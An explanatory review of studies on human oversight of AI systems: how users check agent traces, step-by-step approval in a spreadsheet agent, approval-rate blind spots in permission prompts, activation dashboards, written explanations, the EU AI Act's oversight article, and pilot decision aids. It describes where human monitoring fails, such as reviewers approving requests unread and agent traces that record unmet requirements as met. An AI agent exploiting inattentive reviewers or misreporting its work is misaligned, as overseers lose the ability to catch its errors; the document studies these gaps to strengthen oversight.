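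The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers prepared the requirements and highlights by hand to simulate software that would generate them, basing them on the agent's account of events. A requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. The display repeated the agent's claims in a form that looked like an independent check. A version that tested each requirement against the website would have given participants new information and might have had a different effect.

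Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 verified things like arithmetic, and several then missed an error elsewhere in the run. All of them thought on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, and one said of the search, "I can't really check that." A trace is little help with this because it lists only the sources the agent used.

Letting participants use the web freely may have hidden a benefit of the new interface. Many did the task themselves, which would make the results for the two displays more similar. But several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life, so the study probably overstates how carefully people normally check agents.

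Finding where a run failed is easier than finding out whether it failed. *XAgen*, an Adobe Research tool for people who build multi-agent workflows, turns the log into a diagram and uses a language model to flag likely errors. In a study with eight participants, it helped them locate failures and attribute them to a particular agent or step. Developers who are debugging usually know that something went wrong and will keep looking until they find it, while users who get a plausible answer have no such reason to keep reading.

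### Stopping the agent at each step

By the time a user reviews a finished run, an early mistake may have affected everything after it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tried involving the user earlier. Their agent, PISTA, works inside Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that will affect later steps. At each pause it explains what it did, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user ask a question or request a change to that step alone.

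In a pilot study, people could edit the agent's steps, but five of the eight hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps. PISTA therefore keeps the original version and creates a separate branch for each change that affects later work, so the user can compare the results and go back. Participants in the main study used this feature most. Fifteen of the 16 tried it, while only six used the display of formulas and data ranges.

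The 16 participants, mostly graduate students, did one financial spreadsheet task with PISTA and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them. Each task had five parts. Participants completed 53% of the parts with PISTA and 50% without it, a difference of less than a fifth of a part per person. They identified 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it (34 and 28 in total). Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. The problem counts also include problems that the tool pointed out. It is impossible to tell whether participants found a larger share of the problems with PISTA without knowing how many there were.

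PISTA had clearer effects on how people worked and what they understood. People using it wrote instructions less than half as long, because they could correct one step without restating the whole task. When asked to explain what the agent had done, they mentioned more steps, formulas and reasons. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more strongly that the result was their own.

Participants also trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this trust was well calibrated because people had watched the work and could inspect it. But trust is calibrated when it matches the quality of the results, which was about the same with both versions. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Checking less would be reasonable if PISTA's spreadsheets were more reliable, but participants left nearly half of the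 task unfinished or wrong with either version.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires people to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work won't be enough. Their experiment can't settle this, because the comparison version offered only a summary for review. A fairer test would give one group PISTA's pauses and the other the same explanations, formulas and editing tools after the agent had finished. Pausing still makes practical sense, because a user who finds a wrong formula at the second step can correct it before the agent builds on it.

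### Less trust but no more editing

PISTA raised trust without clearly improving the results. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found that their display lowered trust but didn't measurably change what people did. The display covered the evidence behind a language model's answers rather than an agent's steps, but they measured trust and reliance separately, which the agent studies didn't do.

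PaperTrail breaks a model's answer about a set of scientific papers into individual claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the papers. It marks the answer's unsupported claims and uses red cards to show relevant claims that the answer left out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered. The baseline display, like many commercial products, linked sentences in the answer to passages in the papers.

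The participants, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, each had to improve two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on missions to Mars, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and the baseline for the other. They could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7, and reliance by how much of the draft survived:

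$$\text{reliance} = 1-\frac{D(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Here $x$ is the original draft, $y$ is the edited text, and $D$ is the smallest number of words one would have to add, delete or replace to turn $x$ into $y$. The bars stand for the number of words, leaving out common ones such as "the". For example, if a participant replaced 40 of a draft's 160 counted words, reliance would be 1 − 40/160, or 0.75. A participant who changed nothing would score 1.

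| Measure | Baseline | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by about half a point, but participants kept about three quarters of the draft in both conditions. A designer who had asked people only about trust would have expected them to edit more, and there was no sign that they did. PaperTrail may still have had a modest effect on editing in either direction, because the 95% interval for the change in reliance runs from about −0.12 to 0.16 when the two conditions are treated as independent samples.

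With the baseline, people who trusted the model more kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06). A trust questionnaire might therefore predict how people will act with a familiar display but not with a new one, although 26 people are too few to be sure.

Lack of time seems to be the main reason doubt didn't lead to more editing. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and over half of the participants mentioned the time limit as a problem. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly argues that people using agents at work can act on what they find only if their employer gives them the time, authority and resources.

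The experiment's design may also explain the result. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, but the experiment measured reliance using the draft. A participant could learn from an annotated answer that the model makes unsupported claims and still not know which sentences of the draft to change. To find out whether a sentence needed changing, they had to ask the chatbot about it. A display that marked the draft itself might have had more effect on editing.

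It's also unclear whether less trust and more editing would have been improvements. An answer can be good without including every relevant claim, so the red cards may have lowered trust in answers that deserved to be trusted. The software that extracts the claims also makes mistakes. In a test on hand-labelled abstracts, it recovered 88% of the labelled claims, but a third of what it extracted matched none of them, mostly because it split sentences into smaller claims. The measure of reliance counts how much people edited, whether or not the edits were any good, so leaving an accurate paragraph alone gets the same score as leaving a false one.

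### What an approval shows

Many agents ask for permission before they act, so the user sees the display and makes the decision in the same place. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) describes how this works for agents that run in a terminal, a window where people and programs exchange lines of text. The agent writes out its reasoning and the command it wants to run, and the user approves or refuses. The same text serves as the explanation, the request and the permanent record. An agent that clicks through a website is harder to supervise, because the user can watch each click but can't easily inspect or repeat it afterwards.

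The developer of an agent that asks users for approval can easily count how often they say yes. But the developer can't tell from a very high approval rate alone whether users have stopped reading the requests or nearly all of the requests are fine.

Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. One user reads every request and refuses 18 of the harmful ones, along with 12 harmless ones that look suspicious. Another user also refuses 30 requests, but without reading any of them and for reasons unrelated to their content.

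| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 | 97% |
| Reads none | 0.6 of 20 on average | 29.4 of 980 on average | 97% |

The two users have the same approval rate, but one catches 30 times as many harmful requests. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know which requests were harmful. If the requests a user refuses are no more likely to be harmful than the ones they approve, the user adds no protection. Because harmful requests are rare, collecting enough real cases would take a long time. It is quicker to insert requests known to be harmful, in a setting where approving them does no damage, and count how many the user refuses.

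Decision times are less conclusive. A user who approves a long script in one second can't have read it, but an experienced programmer may need only a second to recognize a harmless command. A more informative sign is whether the same user slows down, or refuses more often, when a request could delete files or spend money. Someone who treats those requests exactly like a request to list a folder's contents probably isn't reading either kind.

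Changes in how users oversee an agent as they gain experience are just as ambiguous. A user who starts to let the agent act without asking may have become complacent, or may have learned which tasks it does well. Most of the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' opening study expected to learn by trial and error where to concentrate their checking. If the same users also interrupted the agent more often, this would suggest that they had moved from approving each action to watching the work as a whole, but giving the agent harder tasks would also lead to more interruptions. The effect of experience should be judged by comparing the share of harmful actions that new and experienced users stop in time on similar tasks.

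The laboratory studies give some reason to suspect that reviewers are inattentive. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems, and others accepted work they had just expressed doubts about. In a log, these approvals would look the same as well-founded ones.

Even well-directed checking takes a lot of time. If reading a request takes 15 seconds, the careful user in the example spends over four hours on 1,000 requests, or about 14 minutes for each harmful one caught. If a better agent made only two harmful requests in 1,000 and the user still caught 90% of them, each catch would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Reading every request would then be worthwhile only if a harmful action took longer than that to fix. A user who stops reading a reliable agent's requests may therefore be making a sensible choice,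 provided that the worst thing the agent could do is easy to undo.

There is a case for asking for approval only where mistakes would be serious. Magentic-UI asks before irreversible actions, such as payments, and PISTA pauses for decisions that affect later steps and groups the minor operations between them. The request also has to offer a useful choice. Participants in the Magentic-UI study could only accept or reject the agent's proposed action, and four of them wanted to be able to suggest a different one.

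An alarm takes less of a person's attention than a permission prompt because it goes off only when something appears to be wrong. OpenAI says a human reviewer responded within minutes to an alarm during training in September 2026, and a pause followed.

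## People shown the workings of a model whose advice they use

Researchers have tested whether showing people how a model produced its answer helps them decide how far to follow its advice on, for example, a price or a diagnosis. The results were discouraging. These tests used much simpler models and came before anyone displayed a chatbot's activations.

### A price model with its weights in view

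Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the weights that the model gave to each feature, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight. The two-feature version was

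$$\text{price} = c + 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet}$$

where $c$ is a constant. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow it more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people using it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant when the experiment was repeated.

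The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who didn't see them. The researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. The other apartment was real and had two bathrooms, and people who saw the weights made worse estimates for it too. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

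In the third experiment, people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million scores 0.5. Again, the simple model with visible weights influenced people no more than the complex model with hidden weights. This time, though, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the large errors.

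Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layouts, and that people who first estimated a price themselves were more likely to notice the layouts. In the fourth experiment, they tested the first idea by warning some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. Participants who got the warning corrected the model more, whether or not they saw the weights, and seeing the weights no longer had a significant effect.

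The warning was more useful than the weights, but the researchers had written it for apartments they knew to be unusual. A real system would have to detect unusual cases itself, and it would miss some and raise some false alarms. The participants were also online workers with no particular knowledge of property, and an expert might find the weights less distracting.

### Clinicians and a model with a planted fault

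A later experiment found the same problem among hospital clinicians, despite their expertise. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each assessed two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

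| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval for the explanations' effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have undone more than half of the harm or added to it.

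University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict a patient's age but presented as a pneumonia detector. On one X-ray, it highlighted the collar bones, ribs and spine, because bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung disease, so the highlighting was good evidence that the model was relying on the wrong features. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The highlighting was accurate and these clinicians had the medical knowledge to see the problem, but they either overlooked it or didn't know what the highlighting implied about the model.

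### TalkTuner: a live gauge of a chatbot's assumptions

Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a chatbot dashboard that would show how the model represents its user and itself. They later built and tested the user part with Chen, Wu and colleagues, as described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their system, TalkTuner, used probes on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B to read how it represented the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat showed the top reading for each attribute with a confidence percentage, and updated it as the conversation went on.

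The user could also change an assumption by clicking an arrow, which "pinned" the attribute, for example by setting gender to 100% male. TalkTuner then pushed the model's activations in that direction while the model wrote a new answer. In one surprising case, a user asked about travel to Hawaii and the model suggested direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

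Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with the chatbot alone, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and the controls. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check those readings. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The probes had scored between 94% and 98% on conversations that language models had written for training and testing, but those scores overstated how accurate the dashboard would be with real people.

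The 78% figure doesn't measure how well the dashboard read the model, though. One man saw on the dashboard that the chatbot had classified him as female, and it kept suggesting dresses, so the dashboard had apparently read the model's mistaken assumption correctly. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. A better test of the probes is to change the activations they read and see whether the answers change. The researchers pushed the activations in opposite directions, such as male and female, on 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 judged which answer fitted which setting. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 80% to 93% of the questions with the probes designed for reading, and for 93% to 100% with a second set designed for control. The readings were therefore connected to the model's behavior, but the dashboard's controls pushed the activations in somewhat different directions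 from the ones it read.

Participants mostly used TalkTuner to experiment. Many pinned different attributes to see how the answer changed, and nearly half found responses they considered biased or stereotyped. One had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives and got an 8-day itinerary after he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three reported more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. These findings are the best evidence in favor of the display, since some of the biases were new even to the researchers. They support the display and controls together, because people found many of the biases by changing a setting and comparing answers.

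In interviews and questionnaires, participants rated their wish to see how the chatbot pictured them at 6.1 out of 7, and eleven said they enjoyed the dashboard. Five also found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Participants filled in the questionnaire only after using both the plain chatbot and the version with controls, so it is unclear how much of their ratings came from seeing the readings and how much from being able to change them.

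Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed who they were, which Chen and colleagues describe as calibrating trust. But a correct guess at someone's age is weak evidence that an exercise plan is safe or a travel itinerary is practical. Participants also trusted the chatbot less when they discovered bias, which is a better reason for doubt. The researchers didn't score the outfits, itineraries or exercise plans, so the study can't show whether the dashboard improved anyone's decisions.

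Interpretability researchers nevertheless expect such displays to improve decisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests that a live dashboard might help users spot errors and could warn them when safety-relevant features activate. The TalkTuner study tested neither use. Its users found biases that were patterns across different settings, whereas a warning would have to identify a single bad answer.

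### Displays of the chatbot's own character

Two follow-up projects displayed the model's representation of itself, the other half of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal. *Neural Transparency* (2025) presented an interface for people who create a personalized chatbot by writing instructions for it. The researchers derived a direction for each trait from pairs of instructions that produce opposite behavior, such as flattery and frankness. The interface used these directions to predict from a new set of instructions how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the finished chatbot would be.

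In an online experiment, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze, which suggests that the display of the model's internal state contained information they lacked. People who saw the display trusted the system significantly more than people with an ordinary interface, but they didn't revise their chatbots any differently. PISTA, the spreadsheet agent that paused at each step, similarly increased trust without clearly improving results.

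The readings didn't affect the revisions, perhaps because people were content with the personality that the display predicted or didn't know which words to change. "Misjudged" means that their expectations differed from the activations, which is a mistake only to the extent that the activations predict the chatbot's behavior. The control group had no display, so some of the rise in trust may have come from simply having a chart on the screen.

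*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) applied a similar display to long conversations, in which a chatbot's behavior can gradually drift. Its main finding is that users' expectations matched the chatbot's changing behavior better when they could see its activations. This is more relevant than a rise in trust, because users have to notice drift before they can respond to it. But better expectations don't guarantee better decisions, since people who saw the apartment model's weights were also better at predicting what it would say but worse at correcting its mistakes.

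### Written reasoning for radiologists

A language model can also explain its answers in words, which doesn't require access to its activations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

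Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't show that it does this better than the plain answer does.

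| What GPT-4 gave | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnoses about as often when it showed its reasoning as when it gave only an answer. Showing the reasoning appears to reduce overreliance only in comparison with listing five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list followed its top suggestion most of the time, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

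Most of the 7.2-point gain came from cases where GPT-4 was right. Asking the model to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so radiologists shown the reasoning had correct advice in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for those shown the plain answer. They followed correct advice at least 90.8% of the time with the reasoning and at most 90.1% of the time without it. Radiologists therefore followed correct advice in at least 72.6% of all cases with the reasoning and at most 67.6% with the plain answer, a difference of at least 5 points before counting any errors they caught.

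Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the advice. Accuracy was still higher with the reasoning in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain answer, but the difference wasn't significant. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made more of a difference. Written reasoning may therefore help radiologists accept good advice, which is a benefit when the model is more accurate than they are, as GPT-4 was here.

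### Reasoning that doesn't reflect the computation

The radiologists were just as willing to accept a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it contained errors. The errors did no harm in these cases, but this willingness suggests that the radiologists mostly judged the conclusion. An explanation can also be medically correct and still not describe how the model reached its answer. A radiologist can find medical errors by checking the explanation against the scan, but someone has to compare it with the model's computation to find out whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

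An earlier experiment used simple classifiers, which made it possible to compare faithful explanations with random ones. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's suggestions. Some saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. The researchers confirmed that the most influential words were a faithful explanation by giving the classifier only those words, and it almost always produced the same label.

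The table shows people's stated trust, on a five-point scale, and how often they changed a correct label to a wrong one when the wrong one was suggested.

| Classifier and measure | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate: stated trust | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 97% accurate: followed its errors | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| 76% accurate: stated trust | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
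| 76% accurate: followed its errors | 11% | 12% | 13% |

With the accurate classifier, faithful highlights lowered people's stated trust but made them much more likely to follow its mistakes, perhaps because the highlighted words gave them a plausible reason to change their minds. This result is fragile because each group had about 32 valid participants and the accurate classifier made about one error per person, so the difference is roughly 11 people who followed an error against 2. The difference disappeared with the less accurate classifier, which made several errors per person.

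Random highlights had one apparent benefit. With the 76% classifier, people who had first agreed with one of its errors switched to the correct label 19% of the time when they saw random highlights, and 5% of the time when they saw none. The highlights were obviously nonsense, which may have made people look again. A language model's written reasoning is unlikely to have this effect, because it is usually fluent and on topic whether or not it describes the computation. Papenmeier and colleagues didn't test plausible but false explanations, and list them as a subject for further research.

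### Ten answers instead of one

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Showing several answers at once gives the user a rough indication of the model's confidence, since disagreement among them suggests that confidence is low. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave 19 university students and staff one question each and showed them a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same color.

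The number of answers had no significant effect on people's ratings of their workload, their trust in the system or how human it seemed, but with so few participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. It didn't measure whether people reached the right answer more often with ten responses, so it provides no evidence about reliance.

In interviews, participants interpreted variation in the model's answers differently. One who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another thought that varied answers about the invention of the light bulb showed how much the model knew, and a third found variation more lifelike. Agreement among answers persuaded participants more consistently. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google."

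The logic puzzle shows why that is risky. Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Of the ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. A user who went with the majority would choose the wrong answer. Requesting more answers wouldn't help, because repetition shows how consistent a model is, and it can be consistently wrong. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, the chance that at least six of ten independent answers are right is about 0.6%.

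Reading the responses closely would have helped more than counting them. Several that name Keira then say that she is the oldest and so can only have a younger brother. Showing ten answers gives the user more chances to notice such a contradiction, but also ten times as much to read. Experiments with pilots are better evidence of whether a display of confidence changes decisions.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

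Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require providers to make this kind of oversight possible for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly using the interpretation tools available. Overseers must also be able to override the output or stop the system, and to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

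These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 assumes that providers can enable overseers to interpret what they see, though it doesn't claim that an explanation is enough for good oversight. The experiments give little support for assuming that overseers can interpret an untested display. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had relevant training, an interpretation tool and the freedom to disregard the model, but the biased model still reduced their accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The apartment experiments also show that two abilities on the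 Act's list can conflict, because people who understood the model better were less likely to override its worst predictions.

A defender of the article could reply that these participants practiced for only minutes, while a professional overseer can train for weeks and learn how a particular system fails. None of these experiments tested such training. The apartment experiments also suggest simpler measures, such as warning overseers about unusual cases and asking them for their own estimate before showing them the model's.

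A provider could plant known errors to test whether its overseers can interpret a display, just as a developer can plant them to test whether users read an agent's requests. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of these errors overseers must catch.

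## Pilots and vehicle operators shown an automated aid's confidence and reasoning

Ice on an aircraft can stall the wing or the tail, so that it no longer produces enough lift and the pilot may lose control. The two kinds of stall require opposite control movements, and the pilot has little time to work out which has occurred. An automated aid can diagnose the problem, but a wrong diagnosis may lead the pilot to make the stall worse. Icing is therefore a demanding test of whether a display helps people follow an aid's advice only when it is right.

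### Changing confidence in an icing aid

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays using three groups of nine pilots. One group had a status display, one a command display and one no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, in which the researchers varied the aid's accuracy, how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

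Wrong information was especially harmful when the icing was unfamiliar. Pilots who have never met a type of icing have less to compare the aid's diagnosis with, so they are less able to notice when it doesn't fit. The evidence for Sarter and Schroeder's preference for status displays is weaker than the evidence that wrong information does harm, because it depends on comparing one group of nine pilots with another.

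Neither kind of display indicates whether the pilot should believe the diagnosis. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that addressed this by giving 30 instructor pilots an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft.

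Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A pilot who has acted on a wrong diagnosis may still have time to recover by reversing that response.

Knowing an aid's overall reliability can only help a pilot choose a general policy, such as always following the aid, whereas confidence that varies from case to case can show which advice to doubt. Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 icing encounters and a pilot alone would be right in 65. If the pilot knows nothing else, the best policy is to follow the aid every time. Now suppose the aid also reports its confidence, and is right in 54 of the 60 encounters where its confidence is high and 16 of the 40 where it is low. The table shows how many of the 100 encounters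 the pilot would handle correctly.

| Pilot's policy | Confidence tracks accuracy | Confidence is unrelated to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 70 | 70 |
| Never follow it | 65 | 65 |
| Follow it only when its confidence is high | 80 | 68 |

An informative confidence display would add ten correct responses. If the aid were just as likely to be right when its confidence was low as when it was high, a pilot who trusted the display would do slightly worse than one who ignored it. The gain also depends on the pilot's ability to outperform the aid when its confidence is low. If the 40 low-confidence encounters involved unfamiliar icing and the pilot could handle only 16 of them correctly, the display would add nothing.

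McGuirl and Sarter's result is the best evidence in this field that showing an aid's confidence improves outcomes. However, each group had only 15 pilots, and the experiment had no sham display, so the moving display might have helped just by keeping pilots more alert to the aid. That explanation fits less well with the finding that pilots who saw the aid's confidence estimated its accuracy more precisely, which suggests that they learned something from the readings.

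### Plans, reasons and predictions

A person supervising several uncrewed vehicles has to judge whole plans as well as single diagnoses, so a confidence figure may not be enough. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an agent should show its operator. The model draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The table gives the model's three levels, with examples from an experiment on uncrewed vehicles.

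| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and plans | The agent proposes a boat to search a sector |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Speed, sensor coverage and suitability of each vehicle |
| 3 | Its predictions and their uncertainty | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" |

Showing an agent's reasoning is useful when the operator knows something the agent doesn't. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which, according to the operator's intelligence reports, no longer matters. If the agent shows only its plan, the operator may not realize that the agent is wasting effort on that constraint.

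Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might not need all three levels, only the plan and its predicted outcome. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defense department, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that this suggestion was untested.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran the clearest test of the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed uncrewed vehicles to defend a base, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and a backup. Each student completed eight missions with the plan alone, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with both its reasoning and its uncertainty.

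The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it hadn't accounted for outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted. Participants received messages with this information and had to notice when it made the backup plan better. Bhaskara's review gives the rates at which they accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the agent was right or wrong.

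| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% of missions they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. Showing them the aid's reasoning improved their decisions on both good and bad recommendations. Showing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with bad recommendations and didn't make participants more suspicious of good ones, which is the improvement a display of internal state should produce.

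Neither response time nor workload increased. With the fuller display, participants trusted the agent's decisions more and also made better decisions, whereas PISTA raised trust among people checking spreadsheets without improving their decisions.

However, the conditions favored the display. The information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The icing experiments show what can happen when the displayed information is wrong too. The agent also made mistakes often enough to keep participants on guard. Operators tend to check a consistently reliable system less, so an agent that was wrong once in 100 missions might get much less scrutiny, however well it displayed its uncertainty.

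Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface that separated predictions from uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload didn't rise. But they took significantly longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. The delay would matter little when planning a patrol, but it could cancel the benefit in an emergency.

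The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with the help of an automated classifier. They made more correct classifications when they saw how accurate and uncertain its sensors were, but they took longer and reported a higher workload.

### A robot that explained itself to a squad

The benefits were less consistent when people monitored an agent instead of choosing between its plans. Selkowitz and colleagues simulated a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and decides for itself when to move, reroute or take cover. Participants watched the surroundings for threats while following the robot on a display. The simulation paused at intervals, and participants answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

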